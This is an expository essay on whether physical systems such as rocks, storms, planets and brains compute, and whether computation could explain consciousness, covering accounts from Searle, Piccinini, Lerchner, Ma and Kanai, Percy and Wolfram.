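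The most important objection here is that the account is circular if computation is supposed to explain minds. Campbell and Yang say that an earlier version of Shagrir's account requires an intelligent agent to interpret the system. If so, a mind must exist before anything computes, so computation can't explain how minds come to exist.

Many defenders reply that representation doesn't need an interpreter. On one theory, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer correlates with temperature. But a rock's temperature correlates with sunshine, so it would represent sunshine. The encyclopedia lists this as one route to pancomputationalism. The semantic account therefore needs a theory of representation that excludes rocks without mentioning minds, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. Shagrir also questions whether a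 theory of computation has to help explain the mind in non-mental terms. He may be right about the sciences that use the notion of computation, but a computational functionalist who wants to explain consciousness can't give up that aim as easily.

### Functions and mistakes

Gualtiero Piccinini tries to define computing without appealing to meaning. On his *mechanistic account*, a system computes if it is a mechanism that has the function of processing medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

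A mechanism in this sense is a set of organised parts, each with something it is supposed to do, like the chambers and valves of a heart. A *vehicle* is what a computing mechanism processes, such as a string of high and low voltages. The rule specifies the output for each input and, where relevant, internal state. The vehicles are *medium-independent* if the rule depends only on certain differences between their parts and not on what they are made of. For example, an adding machine can use voltages, brass cogs or water pressure. A stomach also has a function, but digestion is not medium-independent because it depends on breaking down particular chemicals.

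According to the encyclopedia, a system that processes continuous variables performs analog computation on this account, so the continuously varying positions of the planets don't by themselves disqualify the solar system. It fails to count as a computer because its parts have no functions, and an ordinary rock fails for the same reason. A laptop's parts do have functions, and if nerve cells have the function of processing signals in a medium-independent way, brains compute as well.

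This account has the advantage of making sense of mistakes. Suppose a faulty calculator adds 2 and 2 and displays 5. On the causal account, the calculator has correctly computed some other function, one that gives 5 for those inputs. On the mechanistic account, it has failed to do what it is supposed to, which the encyclopedia calls *miscomputation*. Planets can't miscompute, so if Mars isn't where an astronomer predicted, the astronomer has made the mistake.

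Campbell and Yang object that the account needs an objective theory of functions, which philosophers have struggled for decades to find. Piccinini has proposed one, on which functions are, roughly, regular contributions to the goals of organisms, such as survival, but Campbell and Yang doubt that it is adequate. The problem isn't unique to computation, since biologists already distinguish what a heart is for from what it merely does, such as making a noise. Some critics think that even biological functions depend on an observer.

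Medium-independence causes a different problem, because a description of a heart that mentions only pressures and volumes also fits a plastic pump. If leaving out the material is enough, too many organs will count as computers. Otherwise, defenders need a reason to treat nerve signals differently that doesn't assume the brain uses them to compute. Miłkowski, in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, also thinks an account of computation should include mechanisms but is unconvinced that medium-independence deserves its special role.

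### Neither more nor less information

In more recent work, Piccinini and Neal Anderson look for a condition that concerns only the physical states and the mapping. In their book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, they call the result the robust mapping account. *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* says that the account uses several criteria, and that the central one is *physical-computational equivalence*. This means that as a system changes, its physical states must carry exactly the same information about the computation as the computational states they stand for.

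The bucket of water appears to fail because its states carry too much information. The ripples after two 5-cent coins differ from those after one 10-cent coin, so you could tell from the exact state of the water which coins went in, but not from the computational state "holds 10 cents". The warming rock's states carry too little information, since you can't tell from its temperature alone whether it is about to warm up or cool down.

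The condition also separates a laptop from Campbell and Yang's description of the planets. Rounding a planet's exact position to a label loses information about later readings, but rounding a circuit's exact voltage to "high" usually doesn't.

Anderson and Piccinini grade computational descriptions as weak, robust or strong, depending on how much they require beyond a minimal mapping. They argue that a system implements a computation only if it satisfies a robust description, which must meet the equivalence criterion. They conclude that this rules out both limited and unlimited pancomputationalism. They think cognition involves robust computation, although finding its physical signature in the brain will take empirical research.

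Equivalence alone probably cannot exclude every planet and rock. If exact numbers serve as the computational states, the solar system's physical states carry no more information than the numbers do. Any rock seems to match a machine with one state, because such a machine has no information to carry. To exclude these cases, the account needs a further restriction on what counts as a computation or which mappings are legitimate. It must also specify which physical quantities are relevant, because even a good vending machine may keep microscopic traces of each coin.

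### Encoding a problem and decoding the answer

Horsman and colleagues, who separate computing from prediction by where the process starts, look at how people use a system. *Physical Computing* (Dehghani and Caterina, 2023) lists the requirements of this account: a theory of the device, a way to encode abstract inputs in physical states and decode the results, and at least one physical operation that turns input states into output states. These elements must also fit together as they do in the square of states.

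A laptop meets these requirements when someone uses it to add two numbers. A rock on a hillside doesn't, but pebbles do if a shepherd moves one for each sheep and counts them afterwards. The planets normally don't compute because nobody encodes a problem in them.

The brain is a harder case because no user enters a problem into it. If a second mind had to read its answers, the account would be circular in the same way as an interpreter-based semantic account. But Dehghani and Caterina point out that Horsman and colleagues don't require whatever does the representing to be a mind or the product of one. An organism might therefore do its own encoding through its sense organs and its own decoding through its muscles. It is then difficult to explain why a retina encodes light while a rock that warms in the sun encodes nothing.

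Dehghani and Caterina think the account is too vague about representation and risks becoming as permissive as Putnam's simple mapping account. They try to repair it with category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. In their version, the mapping must preserve the way processes combine. If one physical process follows another, the computation assigned to the whole must be the first process's computation followed by the second's. This constrains the mapping, but a mapping from the planets' motion to the equations that describe it could meet the same requirement. The planets are still excluded because nobody uses them to solve a problem.

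### From computers to conscious systems

Suppose that molecules in a swamp happened to form an exact copy of a working laptop. Nobody designed it and nobody uses it, so one might say that it isn't computing. Now suppose that they formed an exact copy of a person with a toothache. The copy's nerve cells would do everything that the person's do. But on a mechanistic account that derives cells' functions from their evolutionary history, the copy's cells have no functions, so its brain isn't computing. A functionalist who explains the person's toothache by a computation then couldn't explain the copy's in the same way. It is hard to believe that events before the copy existed determine whether its tooth hurts, though some philosophers who tie experience to representation accept that the copy would feel nothing.

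The accounts differ in how much they depend on facts outside the system:

| What the account requires | What could change its verdict while the system stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Similar physical states | Nothing |
| Equivalent information | Nothing |
| An easy translation | Which encodings count as reasonable |
| Representation | What the states refer to, if this depends on the surroundings |
| Function | What the parts evolved or were designed to do, if functions depend on history |
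| Encoding and decoding | Whether anyone or anything uses the system |

The last three requirements give the clearest reasons to say that planets don't compute. They are the hardest to use in a theory of consciousness, because a person's experience doesn't seem to depend on who uses their brain or why it evolved.

The semantic account raises the same problem about a system's present surroundings. The encyclopedia describes two physically identical systems, one surrounded by water and the other by a different liquid that looks just like it. Some philosophers say the systems are in different computational states because their symbols refer to different liquids. If experience depended on those states, two people with identical brains could have different experiences just because the liquids around them were different.

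Defenders can reply with versions that depend less on the outside world. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that computational states represent mathematical objects, such as numbers, and that any two physically identical systems represent the same ones. A mechanist can say that a part's function depends on what it contributes now, not on its history. The swamp copy's nerve cells would then have functions as soon as they began to keep it alive. This helps, but whether a part's activity helps an organism survive still depends partly on where the organism is.

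Another option is to use different notions of computing for different purposes, as Campbell and Yang do. Function and use may be essential to the everyday notion, while a theory of mind needs only causal structure. But anyone who takes this option can no longer exclude storms on the grounds that they have no function or that nobody uses them. They have to show that storms perform the wrong computations for a mind.

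Even a perfect test for computing wouldn't identify the conscious systems. A pocket calculator in use can meet all six requirements in the table, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. If a storm failed the test, that wouldn't show it is unconscious either. Computational functionalists claim only that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, so something else might be sufficient too. Anderson and Piccinini doubt that even the right computation is sufficient, arguing that consciousness most likely involves physical qualities as well as computational properties. If they are right, a machine could perform every computation a brain performs and still have no experience.

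## Whether computation is in the system or in the description

According to the argument from determinism, a system computes because it follows a physical law. Someone can accept the law without accepting that inference. They might hold that the wires between two lamps and the gravity between planets are real, but that "computing" is a description people apply to some physical processes because it is useful. If so, there is no fact about whether a storm computes, and computation couldn't explain consciousness, since a person's toothache doesn't depend on how anyone describes their brain.

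### Syntax and physics

The best-known defence of the view that computation is in the description is Searle's 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* Ten years earlier, Searle had imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for rearranging the characters, without understanding a word. He concluded that *syntax*, meaning the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, is not enough for understanding. He had assumed then that computers have syntax. In the lecture he rejected that assumption, arguing that syntax is not a physical property like mass, so nobody could discover it by examining a machine or a brain.

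Searle compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and Searle quotes colleagues who describe logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese. Functionalists usually count this flexibility about materials as an advantage of their theory, but Searle took it as a sign that computation isn't a physical feature of anything.

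Searle's argument doesn't depend on his example of a wall that runs WordStar. He thought a stricter definition of computation, one that required causal relations between program states, could probably exclude the wall. But he said a physical state would still be a computational state only if someone gave it a computational role. People might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but an object functions as a chair only if someone uses it or regards it as one. In the same way, scientists might find a pattern in the brain that matches a text editor, but the brain would be running a text editor only relative to an interpreter.

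Defenders of computational psychology often reply by breaking a task into simpler ones. A machine multiplies 6 by 8 by adding 6 repeatedly, it adds by changing binary digits, and a switch can change a digit without understanding anything. According to Searle, even "changing a 0 to a 1" is an interpretation, because the switch only changes a voltage. The user of an ordinary computer supplies that interpretation, but a brain would need a second person inside the head to supply it.

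The comparison with chairs is weaker than it looks. Whether a flat rock counts as a chair may depend on how people use it, but its ability to hold a person's weight does not. Chalmers's account of implementation relies on facts of this second kind, about which states would lead to which others. Searle could answer that such facts belong to physics and that calling them computation adds nothing. A functionalist could then drop the word and still claim that experience depends on the pattern of causes. Ma and Kanai allow for this by letting readers who reserve "computation" for symbols with an outside interpreter give Ma and Kanai's view another name. Searle's argument seriously threatens functionalism only if the pattern itself depends on an interpreter.

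### One gate with two names

Bishop and a co-author, S. J. Nasuto, use a simple gate to argue that it does. In *From Maps to Metabolism* they credit the example to a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. The gate gives out 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise:

| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 volts means 1 | If 5 volts means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
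| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table of an AND gate and the fifth is that of an OR gate. Nothing in the metal favours either column. The same swap works for a circuit of any size, as long as it applies to every wire. Each AND becomes an OR, each OR becomes an AND, and each NOT stays a NOT. If the circuit computed f(x) before, it now computes

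NOT f(NOT x),

where NOT reverses every digit. Bishop and Nasuto grant that larger systems allow fewer consistent readings, but they point out that the choice of convention never goes away.

They infer that computational structure can't be what makes a system conscious. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that being an AND gate rather than an OR gate can't matter to consciousness, because which of the two a gate is depends on a convention. Much else stays the same under both conventions. One of the four input pairs gives a different output from the other three. If one input is at 0 volts, changing the other does nothing, and if one input is at 5 volts, the output follows the other. A functionalist can say that experience depends on facts of this kind.

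### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that there is a more basic problem than the choice between two names. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks what the abstract states in the top row of the usual square are. He says that a state such as "red" is a concept, which exists only in a creature that has had many experiences of red and has picked out what they share. He thinks the mapping from a voltage to this concept also exists only in the mind of such a creature, which he calls the *mapmaker*.

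Lerchner distinguishes two ways of dividing continuous physics into separate states. *Discretisation* is physical, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts. In *alphabetisation*, the mapmaker treats a whole range of voltages as one symbol from a fixed list. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event with causes and effects, but it is not a step in the computation, because both voltages count as the same symbol. He concludes that the steps of a computation follow from the mapmaker's rules and not from the physics. He adds that a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages could be playing a melody, playing it backwards, or listing share prices, depending on who reads it.

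This leads him to reverse the order in which functionalists explain consciousness:

```
functionalists:   physics ──▶ computation ──▶ consciousness
Lerchner:         physics ──▶ consciousness ──▶ concepts ──▶ computation
```

If every computation needs a mapmaker with experiences, computation can't be what produced the first mapmaker.

Lerchner also distinguishes simulating a process from *instantiating* it, which means reproducing the physical process itself. A graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. He thinks a silicon copy of a neuron would likewise be only a simulation, because it would reproduce the cell's firing but not its metabolism. He also says that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of pain, so it would switch the same way if its symbols meant nothing. In his view, giving a computer cameras and robotic arms wouldn't turn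 simulation into instantiation, just as adding live sensors to a weather model doesn't make it an atmosphere.

He concludes that no algorithm could make an AI system conscious, however complex the algorithm or capable the system, and that very advanced AI would be a tool without experiences. He allows that an artificial system might have experiences, but only because of its physical makeup, so he doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious.

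### Replies to Lerchner

The example of the rising voltage leaves out what the rest of the circuit does. In the logic chips described earlier, a NOT gate gives a low output for every input above 2 volts, so a rise from 2.1 to 2.2 volts barely changes what the next gate does, whether or not anyone is watching. Ma and Kanai make this point using Piccinini's idea that the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the way a mechanism processes its states can determine which states belong together. The melody example has a different weakness. It concerns a single run, so it ignores the counterfactual condition.

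*Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes Alex Bogdan's complaint that Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already required consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". The complaint seems right. If concepts by definition come from experience, a machine without experience has none, but functionalists never agreed that computing requires such concepts. *Computation Enables Action* also argues that the mapmaker must be part of the brain, and that its work may itself be computation. Lerchner says that the mapmaker is a whole living organism whose metabolism does the sorting. That may be true, but a functionalist will ask why the sorting isn't a computation that other materials could perform.

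The same reply objects to Lerchner's use of simulation. Nerve signals can make an arm pick up a coffee cup, and electrical signals can close a robot's gripper, so processing symbols does change the world. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that computers only describe things, but it doesn't show that the robot feels anything, as the reply admits. Ma and Kanai put the matter more carefully. Glucose is a chemical, so making it requires chemistry. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness also requires particular chemistry, and the example of photosynthesis can't settle that.

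Lerchner's point about the logic gate also seems to apply to brains. A neuron fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, not because it understands that something hurts. Lerchner can answer that pain is identical to some physical state of the living brain, and so has whatever effects that state has. But a functionalist can likewise answer that pain is a pattern of causes that exists physically in a brain and could do so in a chip.

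### Whether mechanisms avoid the problem

The gate example is part of a broader argument against mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's, which treat computation as something that organised physical parts do. Bishop and Nasuto discuss a test that the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed for models in neuroscience. Under this test, a model explains how the brain does something only if its variables correspond to real parts of the mechanism and the links between them correspond to real causes. Bishop and Nasuto think this is a good test of models, but that passing it shows only that a computational description fits the mechanism well, not that the mechanism is computational in itself.

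They support this with an argument about types. If a brain and a chip perform the same computation, the computation can't be identical with either of them. It must be an abstract class to which both belong, and they say someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But things can share a property without anyone having grouped them. Two stones that each weigh a kilogram also belong to an abstract class, and people invented the kilogram, but the stones would balance on a scale even if nobody had.

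Bishop and Nasuto's argument about evolution is better. Miłkowski proposed that natural selection could determine what a brain computes, because a mechanism's function is whatever helped the organism's ancestors to survive. Bishop and Nasuto accept that this narrows the options. But selection acts on what a circuit of nerve cells does, and the circuit would have been just as useful to the animal under any description of its states. This is harmless for the two-name gate, but Shagrir's circuit element raises a harder problem because its AND and OR readings put the middle range of voltages into different groups. Selection might still favour one grouping, for example if the circuit drove a muscle that contracts only above 5 volts, but some parts of a brain may have nothing like this muscle attached to them.

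### Ma and Kanai's two criteria

Ma and Kanai answer these arguments by separating the *interpretation* of a computation from its *implementation*. Calling a voltage "1" or a pattern in a neural network "cat" is interpretation, which they agree depends on an observer. Implementation is the difference that a system's present states make to its later ones.

They propose two criteria that a computational property must meet before it can matter to consciousness. The first is that the property must be *intrinsic to the system*. They test this by relabelling the parts or their states without changing what leads to what. If relabelling makes the property appear or disappear, the property belongs to the description. A triangle's angles pass a similar test, because they stay the same when someone swaps the x-axis and the y-axis.

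The two wired lamps show how the test works. Lamp A takes the value B had, and B takes the opposite of the value A had. If "off" instead counts as 1 for lamp A only, the law becomes "A takes the opposite of B's value, and B takes A's value". The claim that B reverses a value is true under the first labeling and false under the second, so it fails the test. The lamps still go through four states and then repeat, so that property passes.

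The second criterion, *organisation under intervention*, requires that the system's parts influence one another and that changing one has the effects characteristic of that mechanism. The metal strip in an old thermostat doesn't meet it. The strip bends when heated, whatever anyone calls it, but in a simple description it has only one variable, so there are no parts to influence each other. The lamps on a timer don't meet it either, because switching one by hand doesn't affect the other.

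One criterion depends on intervention, which changes what the system does next, and the other on relabelling, which changes only how people describe it. Ma and Kanai think Lerchner confuses these operations when he says that identifying any physical state as a "readout" already requires a mapmaker.

### Three levels of choice

Scientists have to make choices when they describe a system, and Ma and Kanai sort these choices into three levels. The lowest is the choice of labels, such as whether to read a series of voltages as Beethoven or as share prices. Ma and Kanai concede that this choice is arbitrary and that any theory of consciousness that depends on it fails.

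The middle level covers choices about where the system's boundary lies, which variables describe it, and which interventions count. For example, a neuroscientist has to decide whether to study one brain area or several, and whether to record firing rates or membrane voltages. Ma and Kanai admit that theories guide these choices and that the system doesn't automatically determine them. But they say the choices can be wrong, because a neuroscientist can predict that changing one variable will change another and then find that it doesn't. By contrast, calling 5 volts "0" is a convention that no experiment could show to be wrong.

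At the highest level is the choice of *grain*, meaning how finely to divide the states. Once the middle choices are in place, Ma and Kanai think the system's own behaviour can determine the grain. One measure that could do this is *effective information*, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed. The idea is to set a system to each of its possible states equally often and to calculate how much its next state reveals about the setting. For a gate with no randomness, the result in bits is

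−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of input combinations that lead to a given output, and the sum runs over all the outputs.

If Shagrir's element is read as an AND gate, one of the four input combinations gives 1 and three give 0, which comes to 0.81 bits. Reading it as an OR gate gives the same figure, so the measure doesn't favor either reading. If low, middle and high voltages count as three separate states, there are nine input combinations. One gives a high output, one gives a low output and seven give a middle output, which comes to 0.99 bits. By this measure, the three-state description is best, and the element is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate.

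This answer to Shagrir's puzzle is attractive because it doesn't use labels or meanings. But it doesn't make the other descriptions false, and a functionalist would still need a reason to think that only the highest-scoring one matters to a mind. Other measures can also select a different grain. Integrated information theory, for example, identifies consciousness with a particular kind of causal structure and selects the grain where that structure is greatest. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that theorists have to choose the measure, and that the choice depends on what they think consciousness is.

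### What the criteria say about four systems

Ma and Kanai apply their criteria to a *Hopfield network*, in which connected units push one another towards certain stable patterns. A very small one could have four lamps that take turns in a fixed order, each switching to match the majority of the other three. Its two stable patterns are all lamps on and all lamps off. If someone switches off one lamp when all four are on, it soon comes back on, but if someone switches off three, the fourth soon goes off too. Renumbering the lamps changes none of this. Such a network meets both criteria, although Ma and Kanai don't think it is a plausible candidate for consciousness.

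A *lookup table* could give the same results by listing the final pattern for each of the 16 starting patterns. Changing an entry would change one answer, but nothing in the table corresponds to one lamp pulling another back. Ma and Kanai say the table therefore fails the second criterion.

Their third case is a chatbot built on a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. The activity inside the network lasts only while it produces the next piece of text. Anything that persists is in the stored conversation, an external memory or the network's fixed connection strengths. Ma and Kanai conclude that the chatbot lacks an organised state that sustains itself from one session to the next. This conclusion depends on what counts as part of the system. During a conversation, the network keeps rereading its own earlier output, so if the system includes the stored text, its parts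 do influence one another over time.

The last case is Beautiful Loop, a theory of consciousness by Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria. It belongs to *active inference*, an approach in which a brain constantly predicts its inputs and reduces its errors by updating its beliefs or by acting. A conscious system, according to the theory, has a single model of its world, possible interpretations that compete to enter that model, and beliefs that are shared throughout the system. Ma and Kanai think the competition and the sharing have the right form for the second criterion, because experimenters could intervene on them. A system would still fail that criterion if an outside program merely scheduled the competition. They leave open whether the theory meets the first criterion. Its "beliefs" are variables in a model that a scientist wrote, and someone would have to show that these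 variables correspond to the system's own grain.

The solar system appears to meet both criteria too. Moving Jupiter would change the paths of the other planets, whatever anyone called them. Ma and Kanai's reply to Searle therefore doesn't block the argument from determinism. If they are right, there are objective facts about a planetary system's causal organisation that could count as its computation. They say their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for a property to matter to consciousness, and that other conditions have to exclude systems like the Hopfield network.

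### The choices that remain

In *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, Percy (2024) divides the arbitrary choices differently, saying that anyone who assigns an algorithm to a physical system has to decide where the system ends, which of its features count as inputs and outputs, and what their states mean.

The choice of boundary arises when a laptop displays an arithmetic problem and a robot reads the screen, solves the problem and speaks the answer to a blind user. The algorithm that matters to the user runs through both machines. Percy illustrates the choice of outputs with a device that has two binary inputs and two outputs. The first output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the second is 1 only if both are. The device is an exclusive-OR gate to people who look at the first output, an AND gate to those who look at the second, and a machine that adds two binary digits to those who look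 at both. A grandfather clock divides twelve hours into twelve equal parts if one watches the hour hand reach each number, but into eleven if one watches for the hour and minute hands to overlap. Even a display that shows 100 requires a choice of meaning, because 100 is four in binary and a hundred in decimal.

Percy argues that these choices create a *trilemma* for computational theories of consciousness. Such theories are attractive because they are supposed to show that the relevant computation affects what a system does, that any suitable material can perform it, and that only a modest share of physical systems are conscious. According to Percy, every theory he examines has to weaken at least one of these claims. For example, if every choice of inputs and outputs yields a real algorithm, conscious systems may be nearly everywhere. He adds that letting an observer choose does not solve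 the problem, because it would make consciousness itself observer-relative.

Relabelling-invariance removes some of these choices and leaves others:

| What someone has to choose | Example | Does relabelling-invariance remove the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Names for states | AND or OR for the same gate | Yes |
| What the digits refer to | 100 as four or as a hundred | Yes |
| Which physical states to group | Shagrir's element | No |
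| Which inputs and outputs to count | Exclusive-OR, AND or adder | No |
| Where the system ends | The laptop, or the laptop and the robot | No |

Percy treats grouping states as part of assigning meaning, but grouping differs from naming because two groupings can have transition tables that no renaming would make the same. A measure such as effective information might select a grouping, if there is a good reason to use that measure.

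The choice of inputs and outputs is a smaller problem than it seems, because a functionalist can accept that the device with two outputs performs all three computations, as long as very few of the algorithms in ordinary objects are of the kind that produces a mind. Percy thinks such algorithms may be that rare. A billion grains of sand on a flat surface can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but that doesn't imply a huge number of mechanisms. Each grain can fall to the surface only once, so the grains can't form long chains of causes.

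The boundary is the hardest choice to remove. Ma and Kanai argue that experiments can show a boundary to be wrong. But experiments can't choose between two boundaries that both allow accurate predictions. For example, a laptop on its own follows its laws, and so does a laptop with a robot attached. For human brains, researchers have some further evidence, because they can compare people's reports of their experiences with activity in different regions. A storm has no sharp edge and can't report anything, so this method can't show how much of the surrounding air to include.

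## Why a complex description does not show that a system is conscious

Even if scientists could settle where a storm ends and which computations it performs, they would not have shown that it is conscious. Getting from "everything computes" to "everything is conscious" takes a further premise:

1. Every causal system performs some computation.
2. Performing any computation at all is sufficient for consciousness.
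3. Therefore every causal system is conscious.

The second premise is very hard to believe. It implies that implementing an automaton with only one state, which it never leaves, is enough for a mind, and a rock implements that automaton by remaining a rock. Computational functionalists say only that the *right* computation is sufficient, and with that weaker premise the conclusion doesn't follow. Similarly, every piece of metal has some shape, and the right shape is enough to open a particular lock, but most pieces of metal won't open it. Unlimited pancomputationalists don't need the second premise, because they think every system performs every computation, including the right one. But the causal conditions on implementation give good reason to reject their view.

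### A computing universe without minds everywhere

In *Reality Construction Through Info-Computation*, Dodig-Crnkovic accepts that everything computes but rejects panpsychism. She treats information as structure and computation as the process by which structure changes, so quantum processes, chemical reactions and cells all compute. She also says that every living thing has some degree of cognition, since even a bacterium uses information from its surroundings to survive. But she holds that consciousness is a particular process of integrating information, which evolved in organisms with nervous systems.

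Her objection to panpsychism is mainly about method. Scientists can test and improve their models of physical processes, but nobody has a model of the mental life of a vacuum. She compares extending the idea of mind to the whole universe to a homeopathic dilution, which leaves almost nothing of the original substance. She also asks how anyone could become unconscious in a conscious universe.

A panpsychist can answer that the cells of a sleeping person go on having tiny experiences while the person has none. But the panpsychist must then explain what joins those experiences together when the person wakes up, which looks about as hard as explaining consciousness without panpsychism. Dodig-Crnkovic gives a good reason not to build a research programme on panpsychism, though an unhelpful theory could still be true. Her own view is also incomplete, because a person keeps the same nervous system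 in dreamless sleep, so having one can't be enough for consciousness.

### Four ways to measure complexity

Many people would say a brain differs from a storm or a rock because it is much more complex. Whether this is true depends on how they measure complexity.

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of variables. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. The accepted figure was about 100 billion for half a century, according to von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) in *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asks whether we know the number even now. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, or nearly 300 billion for every neuron in a brain. A brain contains about 4 × 10²⁵ molecules, and the air in a small bedroom contains more than ten times as many.

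*Kolmogorov complexity* measures how far a description can shrink. For a string of digits x, it is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

K(x) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = x.

Here U is a universal computer, p is a program for it, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Choosing a different universal computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate between the two machines. To apply the measure to a physical system, someone first has to write its state as digits, to some chosen precision.

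A grain of salt has about 10¹⁸ atoms, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low if one ignores their vibrations, because a short program can alternate sodium and chlorine in three directions and stop at the edges. For nearly all records of a million coin tosses, however, a program can do little better than contain the whole list. There are 2^1,000,000 such records but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one record in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the record itself.

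Noise therefore scores higher on this measure than anything else of the same length. The exact state of a gas also scores very high, because the molecules' positions and velocities follow almost no pattern. To count neurons, some researchers dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei. A complete list of the molecules in that suspension would probably be at least as hard to compress as a list of those in the living tissue.

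Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how long a structure takes to build. Suppose a row of cells follows Rule 110 for a million ticks from a single 1. The final row may look intricate, but a short program can produce it from the rule, the starting row and the number of ticks. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called *logical depth*, which is the running time of the shortest program that prints a given string. His full definition also considers slightly longer programs, since a few extra bits sometimes save a great deal of time.

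Salt is shallow because its program only repeats a pattern, and coin tosses are shallow because their program only copies a list. A brain is presumably very deep, because evolution produced its structure over billions of years, and a program that started from something simple might have to repeat much of that process. A storm probably has some depth too, since its bands of cloud develop from warm water and a rotating planet through a long series of steps.

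Logical depth comes closest to what people mean when they call a brain complex, but it gives implausible results as a test for consciousness. A brain preserved in a jar is about as deep as a living one, and so is a sufficiently detailed scan of it printed in a book, because depth reflects how a structure came about, not what it is doing now.

The last candidate is *universality*, the ability to run any program. An endless row of cells following Rule 110 is universal, but few people think it would feel anything. A newborn baby can't carry out a list of instructions, but that is no reason to think the baby feels nothing. Universality is also of little use to functionalists, because they think consciousness depends on which program a system runs, and a laptop is equally universal whichever program it runs.

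| System | Number of variables | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litre of air | About 10²³ | Very high | Low | Not in ordinary conditions |
| A million coin tosses | A million | Nearly the maximum for its length | Low | No |
| Grain of salt, ignoring vibrations | About 10¹⁸ atoms | Low | Low | No |
| Storm | Far more than the litre of air | Very high | Probably considerable | Nobody has shown that it is |
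| Awake human brain | 86 billion neurons | High | Probably very high | Loosely, with pencil and paper |
| The same brain in dreamless sleep | The same | Still high | Almost the same | Follows no instructions |

Requiring high values for both Kolmogorov complexity and depth might exclude the air and the salt. But it would not separate the last two rows, which describe the same person on the same night, and it would not clearly exclude the storm.

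### Wolfram's change of mind

Stephen Wolfram, who conjectured that Rule 110 is universal, also proposed that almost all processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are equally sophisticated computationally. Under this *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, turbulent air would be as computationally sophisticated as a human brain, which is a more general reason to doubt that computing power separates brains from storms.

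In *What Is Consciousness?* (2021), Wolfram recalled that he used to explain life and intelligence as forms of computational sophistication and assumed that consciousness could be explained the same way. On that view consciousness would be very common, and he thought it reasonable to say that the weather has a mind of its own.

He changed his view while working on a theory of physics in which space consists of a vast network that updates by simple rules. Most of what happens in the network is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only general way to find out what will happen is to run every step. An observer with limited computing power can't do this, so it has to treat many different detailed states as the same. People do the same when they describe air by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual molecules.

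Wolfram now thinks that consciousness depends on this kind of simplification. He calls it a "step down" from general computational sophistication. A conscious brain combines the parallel activity of its many neurons into a single sequence of definite thoughts. The flow of the atmosphere is sophisticated, but it goes on everywhere at once, and Wolfram sees nothing in it that would produce a coherent thread of experience. He also doubts that a brain the size of a planet could form such a thread at the speed of ours, because light takes about 40 milliseconds to cross the Earth and human brains process information in milliseconds.

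Nobody has proved the Principle of Computational Equivalence for natural systems such as storms. But Wolfram's change of mind shows that someone can accept the principle without thinking that storms are conscious. If the principle is true, computational sophistication can't distinguish conscious systems from others, because almost everything has it.

Wolfram's new criterion is less convincing. If a "thread of experience" is just a single ordered sequence of information processing, a simple computer that carries out one instruction at a time seems to have one. If it has to be a sequence of *experiences*, the criterion assumes the consciousness it was supposed to identify. Wolfram suggests that the immune system has some kind of thread of experience, though he admits that calling it conscious seems bizarre. He presents these ideas as preliminary and hopes someone can turn them into formal models.

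### The part of the brain with the most neurons

Brains provide a more direct test of whether the number of parts matters. The *cerebellum*, at the back of the head beneath the rest of the brain, helps coordinate movement. It makes up only a tenth of the brain's weight but contains up to 80 per cent of its neurons, according to *A journey through the anatomy of the cerebellum*. A widely cited count from 2009 put the number of neurons at 69 billion in the cerebellum and only 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Even if the count for the cerebellum were 20 billion too high, it would still have most of the brain's neurons.

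A few people are born with almost no cerebellum. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman whose scans showed no cerebellum. She hadn't walked unaided until she was seven, and nobody could understand her speech until she was six. But she was awake, talked to her doctors, and had a husband and a daughter.

*Small but Mighty* reports that all the well-studied cases involved problems with movement, such as late walking or slurred speech, and with thinking, such as delayed language or poor results at school. This contradicts the myth, which grew out of such cases, that people can lose the cerebellum without any harm. Childhood tumours of the cerebellum, and their treatment, often have similar lasting effects. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* adds that many people with the condition die early, that data on living patients are few and inconsistent, and that small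 remnants of the cerebellum usually survive.

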